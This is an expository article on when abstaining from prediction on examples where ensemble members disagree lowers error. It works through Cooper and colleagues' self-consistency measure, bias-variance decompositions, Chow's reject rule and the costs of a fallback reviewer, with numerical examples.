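# Ensemble disagreement and error: when abstaining on low-agreement examples helps

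## What ensemble agreement measures and why it might mark error

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, trained or sampled for the same task. Engineers usually build ensembles because the members' combined answer tends to be better than a single model's. The members agree more on some examples than on others, and a common rule uses this agreement to decide when to make a prediction. The system predicts when the members largely agree and abstains when they don't, and someone can then send the case to a human reviewer or order another test. The rule doesn't require the right answer, so it can be used at prediction time, when the right answer is unknown. Whether it lowers error depends on facts about the data that can't be determined from agreement alone.

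Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) show the appeal of measuring agreement with an example in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. They used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 people from the US criminal justice system that shares its name with a commercial risk score. They trained 100 logistic regressions (simple models that weight a person's recorded features to produce a probability) to predict who would reoffend within two years, each on a different resample of the training data. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split evenly on another. If a court picked one of these models at random, the second person would have an even chance of being predicted to reoffend.

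The two individuals are extremes, since the appendix on reproducing the figure describes a search through the test set for the most and the least consistent individual. That appendix describes 10 models, while the paper's main text describes 100. Even splits are not rare, though. With random forests (collections of decision trees) trained on the same data, nearly a quarter of the test set came out close to 50–50.

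The models split evenly on the second person, so half of them are wrong whatever that person does. This is the basic reason to treat disagreement as a sign of error. The models all agree on the first person, so they are either all right or all wrong, and the vote doesn't show which.

### Resampling, votes and self-consistency

The resampling method is the bootstrap. The analyst first sets aside a test set, then draws a new dataset at random, with replacement, from the remaining training data and of the same size. Some records turn up more than once and others not at all. For example, 1,000 draws from 1,000 records will typically include about 632 different ones. Repeating the draw B times and training a model on each dataset gives B members, which all predict on the same test set. The resampled datasets stand in for fresh samples from the population, which the analyst usually can't get.

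Cooper and colleagues mostly use ensembles of 101 members. They fix the other sources of randomness, such as the training settings and the optimiser, so that the members differ only because their training data differ. An ensemble whose members differed in random seed or architecture would measure sensitivity to those choices instead.

The majority vote is the label that most members predict. In a two-class task, the minority share, m, is the fraction of members that vote against the majority. If 70 of 100 members predict "will reoffend", that label is the majority vote and m is 0.3.

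Self-consistency is the probability that two randomly drawn members agree on an example. Suppose B₀ members predict class 0 and B₁ predict class 1. There are B(B − 1) ordered pairs of different members, and in 2B₀B₁ of those pairs the two disagree, so:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

For a large ensemble this comes to 1 − 2m(1 − m). It runs from 1, when everyone agrees, down to 0.5, when the vote is tied. (Small ensembles can dip slightly lower: 101 members that split 51 to 50 score 0.495.)

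| Minority share (m) | Self-consistency, large ensemble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.905 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |

Self-consistency falls unevenly as the minority share rises. It drops by 0.18 when the minority share goes from 0% to 10%, but by only 0.02 when it goes from 40% to 50%. Because it always falls as the minority share rises, both measures rank examples in the same order of agreement, and a threshold on one can be converted directly into a threshold on the other.

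The same person can get a different self-consistency score if the models are produced in a different way. For example, Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, apply the measure to a Rashomon set, the set of all models of a given type that are nearly as accurate as the best one. They studied RisCanvi, a risk tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, and derived the lowest average self-consistency that any finite set of two-class models could have over a dataset. The similarly accurate models they found agreed far more than this minimum.

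In work on language models, "self-consistency" also has an unrelated meaning, a majority vote over repeated samples from one model, as in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026). That vote is a procedure for picking an answer, while the quantity Cooper and colleagues define is a probability of agreement, so a reader needs to know which one a claim about "self-consistency" concerns.

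### The abstention rule

The algorithm that Cooper and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. Draw B bootstrap replicates of the training data and train a member on each.
2. Collect the B predictions for the new example.
3. Compute self-consistency from those predictions.
4. If it reaches a chosen threshold, output the majority vote. Otherwise abstain.

Without abstention, this method is bagging, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 1996 and which always outputs the majority vote. The paper criticizes bagging for ignoring the size of the majority. With 101 members, a label can win by 51 to 50, and training two more members might reverse the result. The paper's experiments use a threshold of 0.75, so an ensemble of 101 gives an answer with up to 14 dissenters (self-consistency 0.759) and abstains with 15 (0.745).

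The examples on which the rule makes no prediction form the abstention set, and the rest form the retained set. Coverage is the fraction of examples in the retained set. If the rule abstains on 200 of 1,000 examples, coverage is 0.8.

Adding the option to abstain provably never lowers self-consistency, because abstentions count as agreeing with both labels. This result doesn't establish how abstaining affects the error rate, which needs a separate argument.

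### Optimal prediction, noise, bias and variance

The standard vocabulary for sources of classification error comes from Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*. The definitions below use zero-one loss, which counts each wrong prediction as 1 and each correct one as 0.

Suppose 100 people are identical in every feature the dataset records, and 70 of them are labeled "reoffended". The optimal prediction is the most probable label given the input, so for everyone in this group it is "will reoffend". Noise, n, is the probability that the recorded label differs from the optimal prediction, which here is 0.3. No choice of model removes it. Some of it may come from real unpredictability in what people do, and some from the records. Singh and Castillo point out that COMPAS uses re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, so a person who reoffends but isn't arrested is recorded as not having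 reoffended.

Bias, on a single example, is whether the majority vote of a very large ensemble differs from the optimal prediction. It is either 0 or 1. If such an ensemble votes "will reoffend" for this group, bias is 0; if it votes "will not", bias is 1. (This is the statistical sense of the word. Discrimination against a group is a different matter, although the two can overlap.)

Variance is how much the members' predictions differ from their central prediction, which under zero-one loss is the majority vote. In an example from Domingos, a learner predicts class 1 when trained on 60% of possible training sets and class 0 when trained on the other 40%, so the central prediction is class 1 and the variance is 0.4. In two-class problems, variance equals the share of votes for the minority class.

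Agreement depends only on variance, not on bias. Suppose 60% of members predict "will reoffend" for the group above. Bias is 0, variance is 0.4 and self-consistency is 0.52. If 60% predict "will not" instead, bias is 1, but variance and self-consistency do not change.

Cooper and colleagues define variance a little differently, as the average loss between pairs of members. Under zero-one loss, this is one minus self-consistency. They avoid using the majority vote as a reference point because it flips easily when the count is close, and because the central prediction can be the minority's label when false positives and false negatives are weighted differently. On a two-class example with both errors weighted equally, the two versions of variance rise and fall together. They accept that Domingos's formula for splitting error into noise, bias and variance no longer applies to their measure.

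### The argument that low agreement means high error

The paper's main text gives the argument in brief. Variance is a component of error, the abstention set has high variance by definition, and so one can expect it to have higher error. The appendix then spells this out with a count of mistakes. Let T be the number of test examples and t the error rate over all of them. Let U and u be the size and error rate of the abstention set, and V and v the size and error rate of the retained set. Every mistake falls in one set or the other, so:

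T·t = U·u + V·v, with T = U + V

Examples with low self-consistency have more error due to variance. The argument is that if bias and noise are equally distributed over the sets, splitting off the high-variance examples requires u to be greater than v. At the start of the passage, the abstention set "generally" has the higher error, but by the end it "necessarily" does. Cooper's doctoral dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), repeats the argument essentially unchanged.

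The equation is sound, but it holds for any way of dividing a test set in two. An ensemble with a 20% error rate on 1,000 examples makes 200 mistakes. If it abstains on 300 examples and the error rate on those is 40%, they account for 120 mistakes, leaving 80 among the 700 retained examples, or about 11%. If the error rate on the 300 is 10%, they account for 30 mistakes, leaving 170 among the 700, or about 24%. Both cases satisfy the equation, so the direction of the inequality has to come from the premises about variance, bias and noise. Someone relying on the argument needs to check those premises.

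One premise is that more variance brings more error. For squared loss, the usual measure in problems with numerical answers, variance is one of the components that add up to the expected error. For zero-one loss with two classes, Domingos proves that variance raises error on unbiased examples and lowers it on biased ones, so inferring high error from high variance requires a condition on bias.

The other premise is that bias and noise are equally distributed across the groups of examples, which the paper calls "a reasonable assumption, on average, in our setup". Elsewhere in the appendix, it treats both quantities as constant because noise belongs to the data and bias to the type of model, so neither changes, in expectation, from one ensemble member to the next. This reasoning supports constancy across models, but the argument requires equality across groups of examples. Here the groups come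 from sorting examples by agreement, which may or may not also sort them by noise or bias. This is hard to check because, as the paper acknowledges, the optimal classifier is usually unavailable, so experimenters often cannot estimate noise or bias directly.

Self-consistency makes no use of the recorded label, and the paper notes that a learning process can be perfectly self-consistent and inaccurate. Its appendix has examples from COMPAS and from Old Adult, a dataset for predicting income, on which the members were consistent and mostly wrong. It suggests that some of these might reflect biased labels and leaves the idea for later work. Disagreement cannot reveal a shared error, which is a mistake that most or all members make together. Agreement can also hide noise. If every member accurately gives a person a 51% chance of reoffending, every member predicts "will reoffend" and self-consistency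 is a perfect 1, even though 49 out of 100 such people will not reoffend.

Before testing any of this, we need to specify whether u and v count the mistakes of individual members or those of the majority vote. Member error is the average error rate of a randomly chosen member, and vote error is the error rate of the majority vote. Cooper and colleagues define expected error as an average over the models that a learning process could produce, which is member error, but the algorithm outputs a vote. The two error rates can differ greatly. Sasahara and colleagues consider an idealised panel of 20 advisers who err independently and are each right 90% of the time. At least two advisers end up on each side about 61% of the time, but the majority is still right in more than 99.999% of cases.

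## Deciding which error should fall

Abstaining can lower one error rate without lowering another. For example, suppose an ensemble predicts on 2,000 cases with known labels, and its majority vote is wrong on 232 of them, or 11.6%. An abstention rule excludes 300 cases, on which the vote would have made 96 mistakes (32%). On the remaining 1,700, the vote makes 136 mistakes (8%). Whether error has fallen, and by how much, depends on which cases are counted and what happens to the 300.

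### The error rate on retained cases

Let a be the abstention rate, which here is 300 out of 2,000, or 0.15. Dividing the identity T·t = U·u + V·v by T gives the overall error rate as a weighted average:

t = a·u + (1 − a)·v

Subtracting v from both sides gives the change in the error rate:

t − v = a(u − v)

In the example, this is 0.15 × (32% − 8%), or 3.6 percentage points, the fall from 11.6% to 8%. For a fixed predictor, the retained cases have a lower error rate than the full set exactly when the abstained cases have a higher one. The gain also depends on how often the rule abstains. With the same gap between u and v, abstaining on 2% of cases would lower the error rate by only about half a percentage point.

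The same condition is that abstention and error are positively correlated. If each case gets one score of 1 or 0 for whether the rule abstains on it and another for whether the vote is wrong, the covariance of the two scores is a(1 − a)(u − v), which is positive exactly when u is greater than v. The correlation in the example is only about 0.27, but abstaining still cuts the error rate by almost a third.

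Random abstention does not lower the error rate on the remaining cases, on average. A random 300 cases would contain about 35 of the 232 mistakes, leaving about 197 among the other 1,700, which is still 11.6%. The rate will be slightly higher or lower in any single random draw, so a small drop on a test set may be luck. A claim that the rule works therefore needs a confidence interval for u − v.

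### Rates and counts

Abstaining can't increase the number of mistakes a system makes, because the system makes no predictions on the abstained cases. Balsubramani (2016), in *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction*, counts error this way. Raising the permitted abstention rate therefore always helps, and a system that abstains on everything has zero error.

Abstaining can raise the error rate even as it reduces the number of mistakes. If the 300 abstained cases had contained only 15 mistakes, the system would have made 217 mistakes on 1,700 cases instead of 232 on 2,000, and its error rate would have risen from 11.6% to 12.8%.

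*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls the error rate among accepted predictions the selective risk, and the number of mistakes on accepted predictions divided by all cases the generalized risk. In the example, these are 8% and 6.8% (136 out of 2,000). The paper recommends selective risk for telling a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong, and generalized risk for comparing methods across many thresholds. Switching between the two measures substantially changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets. A reader who sees "error fell to 6.8%" should check whether the denominator is all cases, because random abstention would then also produce part of the fall.

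### What happens to the abstained cases

Someone usually has to decide the abstained cases anyway. Balsubramani gives the example of a general practitioner who refers a patient with ambiguous symptoms to a specialist. Let h be the error rate of the fallback, which may be a person, another system or a default decision. Error over all cases is then a·h + (1 − a)·v, and the change from the original error rate is:

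a(h − u)

Overall error falls only if the fallback makes fewer mistakes on the abstained cases than the vote would have made on them.

| Who decides the 300 cases | Mistakes on the 300 | Mistakes on all 2,000 | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority vote | 96 | 232 | 11.6% |
| A fallback with 20% error | 60 | 196 | 9.8% |
| A fallback with 32% error | 96 | 232 | 11.6% |
| A fallback with 40% error | 120 | 256 | 12.8% |

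The error on retained cases is 8% in every row, so we can't use it to tell a useful fallback from a harmful one. A fallback reduces overall error only if its error rate on the abstained cases is below 32%, the vote's error rate on those cases.

The value of h also has to be measured on the abstained cases. A reviewer who errs on 10% of ordinary cases may err on 35% of the ones that split the ensemble, which would be above the break-even point. It is also easy to overlook what happens when nobody reviews an abstained case. If a lender's system abstains on a loan application and nobody follows up, the applicant is in effect refused. If half of the 300 applicants would have repaid, refusing them all is wrong 150 times and raises overall error to 14.3%.

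*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining components into reliable systems, describes escalating a hard case to a stronger system as "just abstention with a fallback", with the same guarantees. One is that if the confidence score is calibrated (its stated probabilities match how often the system is right), a stricter threshold never raises the error rate on retained cases. This guarantee doesn't cover the fallback's mistakes on escalated cases.

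### Chow's rule

Often the fallback takes time or money, or its error rate is unknown. The standard approach is then to assign a penalty to abstaining. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the optimal tradeoff between mistakes and abstentions, and the resulting rule is called Chow's rule. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for an abstention. The expected penalty for predicting is then the probability that the prediction is wrong, so the best policy is to abstain whenever that probability is greater than c.

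With two classes, this means abstaining when the probability of class 1 lies between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example. The system predicts class 1 if its probability is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. If c is above 0.5, the system should never abstain, because the more likely of two labels is wrong at most half the time.

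Whether to abstain depends on the ratio of the two costs. If a wrong decision costs $500 and a review costs $100, then c is 0.2, assuming the review always gets the right answer. If the review costs $50 but the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the expected cost is $50 plus 10% of $500, which is again $100. A single threshold can therefore account for both a fallback's price and its error rate.

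In the 2,000-case example, predicting on everything gives a total loss of 232 and using the rule gives 136 + 300c, so the rule lowers the total loss if c is below 0.32. But Chow's rule applies to each case, and a group with an average error of 32% can include many cases on which the vote is almost certainly right. Sending those cases to a fallback with 20% error adds errors.

Published results show how large this effect can be. *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter* (Ding, Cao and Luo, 2023) reports the error of an ensemble of five neural networks at different levels of coverage on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The paper averages the members' class probabilities and ranks images by the highest average, instead of counting votes. The first two columns below are its results. The last two follow from the identity above and assume a hypothetical fallback with 20% error.

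| Coverage | Error on retained images | Error on the latest tenth abstained | Overall error with the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.31% | – | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.68% | 38% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 0.45% | 12% | 4.4% |
| 70% | 0.17% | 2% | 6.1% |

Handing the first tenth of images to the fallback is worthwhile because the ensemble gets 38% of them wrong. Handing over the second tenth adds errors, since the ensemble gets 12% of those images wrong and the fallback gets 20% wrong. At 70% coverage, the error on retained images is only 0.17%, but the whole system makes more mistakes than it would without abstaining.

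Some organisations can't specify a cost but can set a target, such as "at most 5% error on the cases we decide" or "decide at least 80% of cases". Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both targets lead to the same kind of policy as a fixed cost. The system predicts when a case's expected error is below a threshold, abstains when it is above, and may choose between the two at random when it is exactly at the threshold. This holds even for a classifier that is far from optimal. With a 5% error target, the threshold is generally higher than 5%, because easy cases lower the average error enough to allow some harder ones.

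For these policies, a score only has to rank cases correctly by expected error; it doesn't have to be a probability. This helps the ensemble rule, because a minority share of 0.2 doesn't mean the vote has a 20% chance of being wrong. Applying an abstention penalty of 0.2 therefore requires labelled cases to find the level of agreement at which the error rate reaches 20%. If expected error doesn't rise steadily as agreement falls, a single cutoff on agreement isn't the best policy for some penalties.

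Some evaluation measures assume a cost for abstaining without stating it. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes a "combined quality" score, which is the share of cases that the system either accepts and gets right or rejects and would have got wrong. The example scores 83% (1,564 correct predictions plus 96 justified abstentions, out of 2,000), but would score 88.4% without abstention. On this measure, abstaining on a group of cases helps only if the predictor is wrong on more than half of them, which is equivalent to setting c at 0.5. That is far too strict when a review costs much less than a mistake.

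### Separating the gain from voting and the gain from abstaining

The identity assumes that the same predictor produces t, u and v. Many reported comparisons break this assumption by comparing a single model's error on all cases with a vote's error on the retained ones. On Old Adult, Cooper and colleagues report that individual random forests have an average error of 17%, while the ensemble's error on its retained set is 8%. The second figure uses a vote instead of a single model and also excludes the low-agreement cases.

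The paper doesn't report the vote's error on all cases, but its other numbers allow a rough estimate. The error rates by sex imply that about two-thirds of the test cases are men, which puts the overall abstention rate at about 23%. Error in the abstention set was close to 40%, so the vote's error on all cases would be about 0.23 × 40% + 0.77 × 8%, or 15%. On this estimate, voting accounts for about 2 of the 9 points and abstaining for about 7. This assumes that the 40% is the vote's error. If it is the average member's error, the vote's error on those cases was probably lower, and voting accounts for more of the 9 points.

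Voting usually lowers error, but it can also raise it. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, note that the vote's error can be as much as twice the average member's. For example, if 51% of members are wrong on a fifth of the cases and every member is right on the rest, member error is about 10% and vote error is 20%. They prove that voting can't raise error if the ensemble is what they call competent. Roughly, this means that cases where a large minority of members is wrong are at least as common as cases where a similarly narrow majority is wrong. The condition held on the image, text and tabular tasks they checked. They also show that voting in a competent ensemble lowers the error rate by at most the rate at which two random members disagree.

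The gains from voting and from abstaining are hard to separate because both come largely from the same cases. Ding and colleagues tested this on six image and text datasets. They sorted the test cases by how far the members' predicted probabilities diverged, then used the ensemble on the more divergent half and a single member on the other half. The result was almost identical to using the ensemble everywhere. When they used the ensemble only on the less divergent half, the result was almost identical to using a single member everywhere. A rule that abstains on disagreement therefore excludes many of the cases where voting helps most.

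Suppose that the average member in the 2,000-case example makes 300 mistakes, split as follows:

| | All 2,000 | Abstained 300 | Retained 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 300 (15.0%) | 140 (46.7%) | 160 (9.4%) |
| Majority vote | 232 (11.6%) | 96 (32.0%) | 136 (8.0%) |

Voting and abstaining together reduce the error from 15% to 8%, a drop of 7 points. If voting comes first, it lowers the error to 11.6% and abstaining then lowers it to 8%, so voting accounts for 3.4 points and abstaining for 3.6. If abstaining comes first, it lowers the error to 9.4%, so it accounts for 5.6 points and voting for the remaining 1.4.

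Both splits are correct, and which one to use depends on what would be done without abstaining. Someone who has already trained the ensemble could use its vote on every case, so abstaining lowers their error by 3.6 points. The average member's row applies to a hospital that has to keep its one approved model but can use an ensemble to flag doubtful cases. In that row, the same abstentions lower error by 5.6 points, and the break-even error for a fallback is 46.7% instead of 32%.

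## How one model's error depends on agreement, bias and noise

The argument for abstaining assumes that if bias and noise stay the same, more variance means more error. Whether that is true depends on the loss function, the rule for scoring mistakes.

### Squared loss

Squared loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. Suppose an ensemble predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. Patients with a particular set of recorded features stay 10 days on average, with a variance of 4. The members' predictions for these patients average 11 days, with a variance of 9. The expected squared error of a randomly chosen member is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, where the 1 is the squared difference between the two averages.

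To see why the three numbers add up, write o for the outcome and y for a member's prediction, with averages ō and ȳ. Then:

o − y = (o − ō) + (ō − ȳ) + (ȳ − y)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross products. The differences o − ō and ȳ − y both average to zero, and they are independent because the members never saw this patient's outcome in training. All three cross products therefore average to zero, which leaves:

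expected squared error = noise + squared bias + variance

Because the error is a sum, its average over a set of examples is the sum of the average noise, average squared bias and average variance. If the abstention set and the retained set have the same average noise and the same average squared bias, the difference in their average errors equals the difference in their average variances. For example, if another group of patients had a variance of 2 instead of 9, with the same bias and noise, the error would be 7 instead of 14. The argument is therefore valid as it stands for squared loss.

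Few loss functions have what Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, calls a "clean" decomposition, a sum in which the noise term depends only on the labels, the variance term only on the predictions, and the bias term only on the central values of the labels and predictions. Among continuous, symmetric losses that are zero only for an exact prediction, squared error is the only one that has it, up to a change of variables. Heskes concludes that zero-one loss can't have a clean decomposition.

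Adding bias and variance can give the wrong error rate. Suppose an example has no noise and 60% of members predict the wrong label. Bias is 1 and variance is 0.4, which add up to 1.4, but the members' error rate is 0.6. Subtracting the variance from the bias gives the correct rate.

### Two classes under zero-one loss

Domingos gave a short proof of when to add the variance and when to subtract it. For one input, let n be the noise, which is at most 1/2 in a two-class task, and let q be the share of members that predict the optimal label.

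1. A member that predicts the optimal label is wrong when the recorded label differs from it, which has probability n.
2. A member that predicts the other label is wrong when the recorded label is the optimal one, which has probability 1 − n. This step relies on there being only two labels.
3. A randomly chosen member's error is therefore qn + (1 − q)(1 − n).
4. If the example is unbiased, the majority predicts the optimal label, so q = 1 − m. Substituting this gives a member error of **n + (1 − 2n)m**.
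5. If the example is biased, only the dissenting minority predicts the optimal label, so q = m. Substituting this gives a member error of **1 − n − (1 − 2n)m**.

Domingos writes the result as c₁ × noise + bias + c₂ × variance, where c₁ is 2q − 1 and c₂ is 1 on unbiased examples and −1 on biased ones. The two formulas in bold are the same theorem in terms of the minority share. (The sentence that introduces the theorem in his paper has a misprint. It has variance increasing error on "biased" examples, where it should read "unbiased".)

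With 5% noise, the formulas give these error rates:

| Minority share (m) | Member error, unbiased example | Member error, biased example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.20 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.30 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.40 | 41% | 59% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

Disagreement lowers error on biased examples because the models that disagree with the ensemble's wrong vote are usually right. When all the models agree on the wrong label, any of them can be right only by luck.

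When the members split evenly, member error is 50% whatever the bias or noise. As disagreement increases, member error therefore rises toward 50% on unbiased examples and falls toward 50% on biased ones.

Noise reduces the effect of disagreement on error. In the earlier example of 100 people with identical records, 70 reoffended, so n is 0.3. If all members predict "will reoffend", 30% of their predictions are wrong. If 40% of members dissent, 46% are wrong. If the majority predicts "will not" instead, the error is 70% when members are unanimous and 54% when 40% dissent. Either way, a 40% minority changes the error by 16 points, compared with 36 points when noise is 5%. When n is 1/2, either prediction is wrong half the time, so disagreement has no effect on error.

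Disagreement on biased examples can substantially affect error on real data. Domingos trained decision trees on 100 bootstrap samples of each of 30 standard datasets. At any given tree depth, variance on biased examples typically reduced error enough to offset a large fraction of the increase from variance on unbiased ones. He assumed that the data had no noise because noise is hard to estimate. An unusual recorded label could therefore make an example count as biased even when the vote was the best available prediction, so the experiment probably overstates how much of the offset came from bias.

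### More than two classes

With three or more labels, a member that disagrees with a wrong vote may be wrong too. Domingos's multiclass theorem therefore replaces the factor of −1 on biased examples with minus the share of disagreeing members that predict the optimal label. The factor on noise also changes, because when the recorded label differs from the optimal one, a member that misses the optimal label may not match the recorded label either.

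*Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions* (James, 2003) gives an example in which two classifiers have the same bias, noise and variance but different errors. The classifier columns show how often each classifier predicts a given label when trained on different samples.

| Label | Probability of being the recorded label | Classifier 1 predicts it | Classifier 2 predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
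| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The optimal prediction is label 0, but both classifiers predict label 1 most often, so both are biased. Always predicting label 1 would be wrong 60% of the time. The first classifier is wrong slightly less often, 59% of the time, because when it doesn't predict label 1 it usually predicts the optimal label. The second is wrong 71% of the time because it usually predicts the least likely label instead. Two random predictions from the same classifier agree 42% of the time for each classifier, so the two have the same self-consistency despite their different error rates.

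If members spread evenly over ten classes, each is right one time in ten, so member error is 90%, compared with 50% for an even split over two classes. Disagreement is therefore a stronger sign of error with ten classes than with two.

James also simulated a task with 26 classes and compared seven classifiers. The single decision tree had a variance of 25.1%, which added only 8.2 points to its error. Linear discriminant analysis, a simpler method that suited the simulated data, had a variance of 10.5%, which added 1.7 points. Across the seven classifiers, the correlation between variance and the error it added was 99%. The added error was not negative for any classifier in this simulation or in a second one with 10 classes. This is some evidence that variance usually increases error overall. But these figures are averages for whole classifiers, and an abstention rule has to sort the examples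 within one ensemble, so the correlation doesn't apply directly.

### Testing the argument with equal bias and noise

Domingos's theorem covers one example at a time, while Cooper and colleagues compare averages over two sets. The formula that connects them is not in the theorem, but it follows from the theorem by averaging. Suppose that:

- every example in both sets has the same noise, n;
- the same fraction of examples, β, is biased in both sets;
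- within each set, bias is unrelated to the minority share, so biased and unbiased examples have the same average m.

Call the mean minority share m_A in the abstention set and m_R in the retained set. A fraction 1 − β of the abstained examples follows the unbiased formula and a fraction β follows the biased one, so the member error on the abstention set is:

u = (1 − β)[n + (1 − 2n)m_A] + β[1 − n − (1 − 2n)m_A]

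Collecting the terms gives:

u = n + β(1 − 2n) + (1 − 2n)(1 − 2β)m_A

The formula for v is the same with m_R in place of m_A. Subtracting one from the other removes the terms that the two sets share:

**u − v = (1 − 2n)(1 − 2β)(m_A − m_R)**

The last factor is positive because the rule abstains where members disagree more. The factor 1 − 2n is positive unless the labels are pure chance. But 1 − 2β is positive only if fewer than half of the examples are biased. The argument requires this condition as well as equal bias and noise, though the appendix that presents the argument leaves the condition out.

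The table uses 5% noise, with a mean minority share of 0.40 in the abstention set and 0.05 in the retained set.

| Fraction biased in both sets (β) | Member error, abstained (u) | Member error, retained (v) | u − v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 31.5 points |
| 0.10 | 42.8% | 17.6% | 25.2 points |
| 0.30 | 46.4% | 33.8% | 12.6 points |
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 51.8% | 58.1% | −6.3 points |

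Abstaining on low-agreement examples works well when 10% of examples are biased, but when 60% are biased, the members are wrong more often where they agree, and abstaining raises a single model's error rate.

The last row is not very worrying for an ordinary test set, where the missing condition is mild. Under these assumptions, member error on the full test set is above 50% whenever β is above 1/2. A two-class model that does worse than a coin toss is easy to notice with labelled data, and reversing its predictions would improve it. The condition is harder to rely on for a small subgroup or for new data without labels.

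The condition is even weaker with more than two classes. Suppose there is no noise and, when the vote is wrong, a share r of the dissenting members predict the right label. By the same averaging, more disagreement means more error as long as β is below 1/(1 + r). With two classes, r is 1, so the limit is 1/2. In a ten-class task where the dissenters split evenly among the nine other labels, r is 1/9 and the limit is 0.9.

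The assumption that bias is unrelated to disagreement within each set also matters. Suppose a set of 100 noise-free examples has 20 biased ones and a mean minority share of 0.10. If the members split evenly on the 20 biased examples and agree on the rest, member error is 10%. If they agree on the biased examples and split evenly on 20 of the unbiased ones, it is 30%. Average bias and variance are the same in both cases. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study of how AI models' errors divide into bias and variance, notes that the two can't be averaged separately over a dataset in Domingos's decomposition, because the sign on variance differs from example to example. The study therefore doesn't use zero-one loss to calculate what share of error comes from variance.

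### When bias differs between the sets

Equal bias is harder to assume, because the rule picks the two sets by agreement and bias may vary with agreement. Suppose none of the abstained examples are biased, while 45% of the retained ones are. With the same noise and minority shares as before, member error is 41% on the abstention set and 46.0% on the retained set. Abstaining now raises the error rate because it removes examples that the members disagree on but mostly get right, and keeps many that they agree on but get wrong. This happens even though fewer than half of the examples in each set are biased.

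A rearrangement of the formula for u makes it easier to see how large the difference in bias has to be. For either set, with m̄ as its mean minority share:

member error = 1/2 − 1/2 × (1 − 2n)(1 − 2β)(1 − 2m̄)

The abstention set has higher error than the retained set when the product of its agreement, bias and noise factors is smaller. If noise is equal in the two sets, the noise factor cancels. The next table assumes an entirely unbiased abstention set and keeps m_R at 0.05. It gives the fraction of retained examples that would have to be biased for abstaining to stop lowering member error.

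| Mean minority share, abstained | Biased fraction of the retained set at break-even |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 38.9% |
| 0.30 | 27.8% |
| 0.20 | 16.7% |
| 0.10 | 5.6% |

Abstaining only on close splits can help even when the retained set has a lot of bias. If the rule also abstains on mild disagreement, the retained set must have much less bias for abstaining to help, because members are right most of the time on an unbiased example where only 10% disagree with the majority.

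Noise enters the product in the same way as bias. If neither set is biased and the abstention set has no noise, the percentages in the table are also the noise levels in the retained set at which abstaining stops helping. So abstaining can also fail to help when the premise of equal noise is false.

Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, measured squared-loss bias and variance image by image for ensembles of neural networks. On the images that the ensemble classified correctly, the two rose together. A straight line fitted to their logarithms explained between 97.7% and 99.6% of the variation in four combinations of network and dataset. In these ensembles, then, squared bias was higher on images with more disagreement, which favours abstaining.

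This evidence for the rule is weaker than it looks, partly because some of the pattern is arithmetic. If members cast hard votes in a two-class task and the majority matches the recorded label, the squared bias is m² and the variance is m(1 − m), so both must rise with m. The close fit also held only for correctly classified images, and it didn't appear with small networks. On misclassified images, squared bias was larger than variance, so an image can have little disagreement and a large bias. Such images could reverse the rule, and finding them requires checking for errors that the members share.

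### Whether other definitions rescue the argument

One of the several definitions of bias and variance proposed for zero-one loss does make variance a positive component of error. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996) introduced it in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* to avoid the negative variances that earlier definitions allowed. As James explains, they apply squared loss to probabilities. In a two-class task, their squared bias is the squared gap between the probability of a label and the share of members predicting it, and their variance is m(1 − m). For a large ensemble, this is half the variance that Cooper and colleagues use, so Cooper and colleagues' claim that variance is a component of error is true under Kohavi and Wolpert's definitions.

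The difficulty then moves to the premise of equal bias. With 5% noise, the terms are:

| Members' votes | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Member error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for the optimal label | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0 | 5% |
| 60% for the optimal label | 0.0475 | 0.1225 | 0.24 | 41% |
| 40% for the optimal label | 0.0475 | 0.3025 | 0.24 | 59% |
| None for the optimal label | 0.0475 | 0.9025 | 0 | 95% |

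The errors are necessarily the same as under Domingos's definitions, but the squared bias now changes whenever the vote does. Two sets chosen to differ in agreement could have equal average bias only by coincidence. For example, an abstention set of examples like the 60% row would have the same average bias as a retained set in which the members were always unanimous but chose the wrong label on 13.3% of examples. The definitions also assign some bias to a classifier that always makes the optimal prediction, as the first row shows. *A unifying approach on bias and variance analysis for classification* (Zor and Windeatt, 2021) lists this as one of the definitions' drawbacks.

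Kong and Dietterich's 1995 definition has the opposite problem. They define variance as member error minus bias, so it is negative on biased examples. In the last two rows of the table, it would be −0.41 for the split vote and −0.05 for the unanimous one. A set with a lot of disagreement would then no longer necessarily have high variance, so the argument would fail at its first step.

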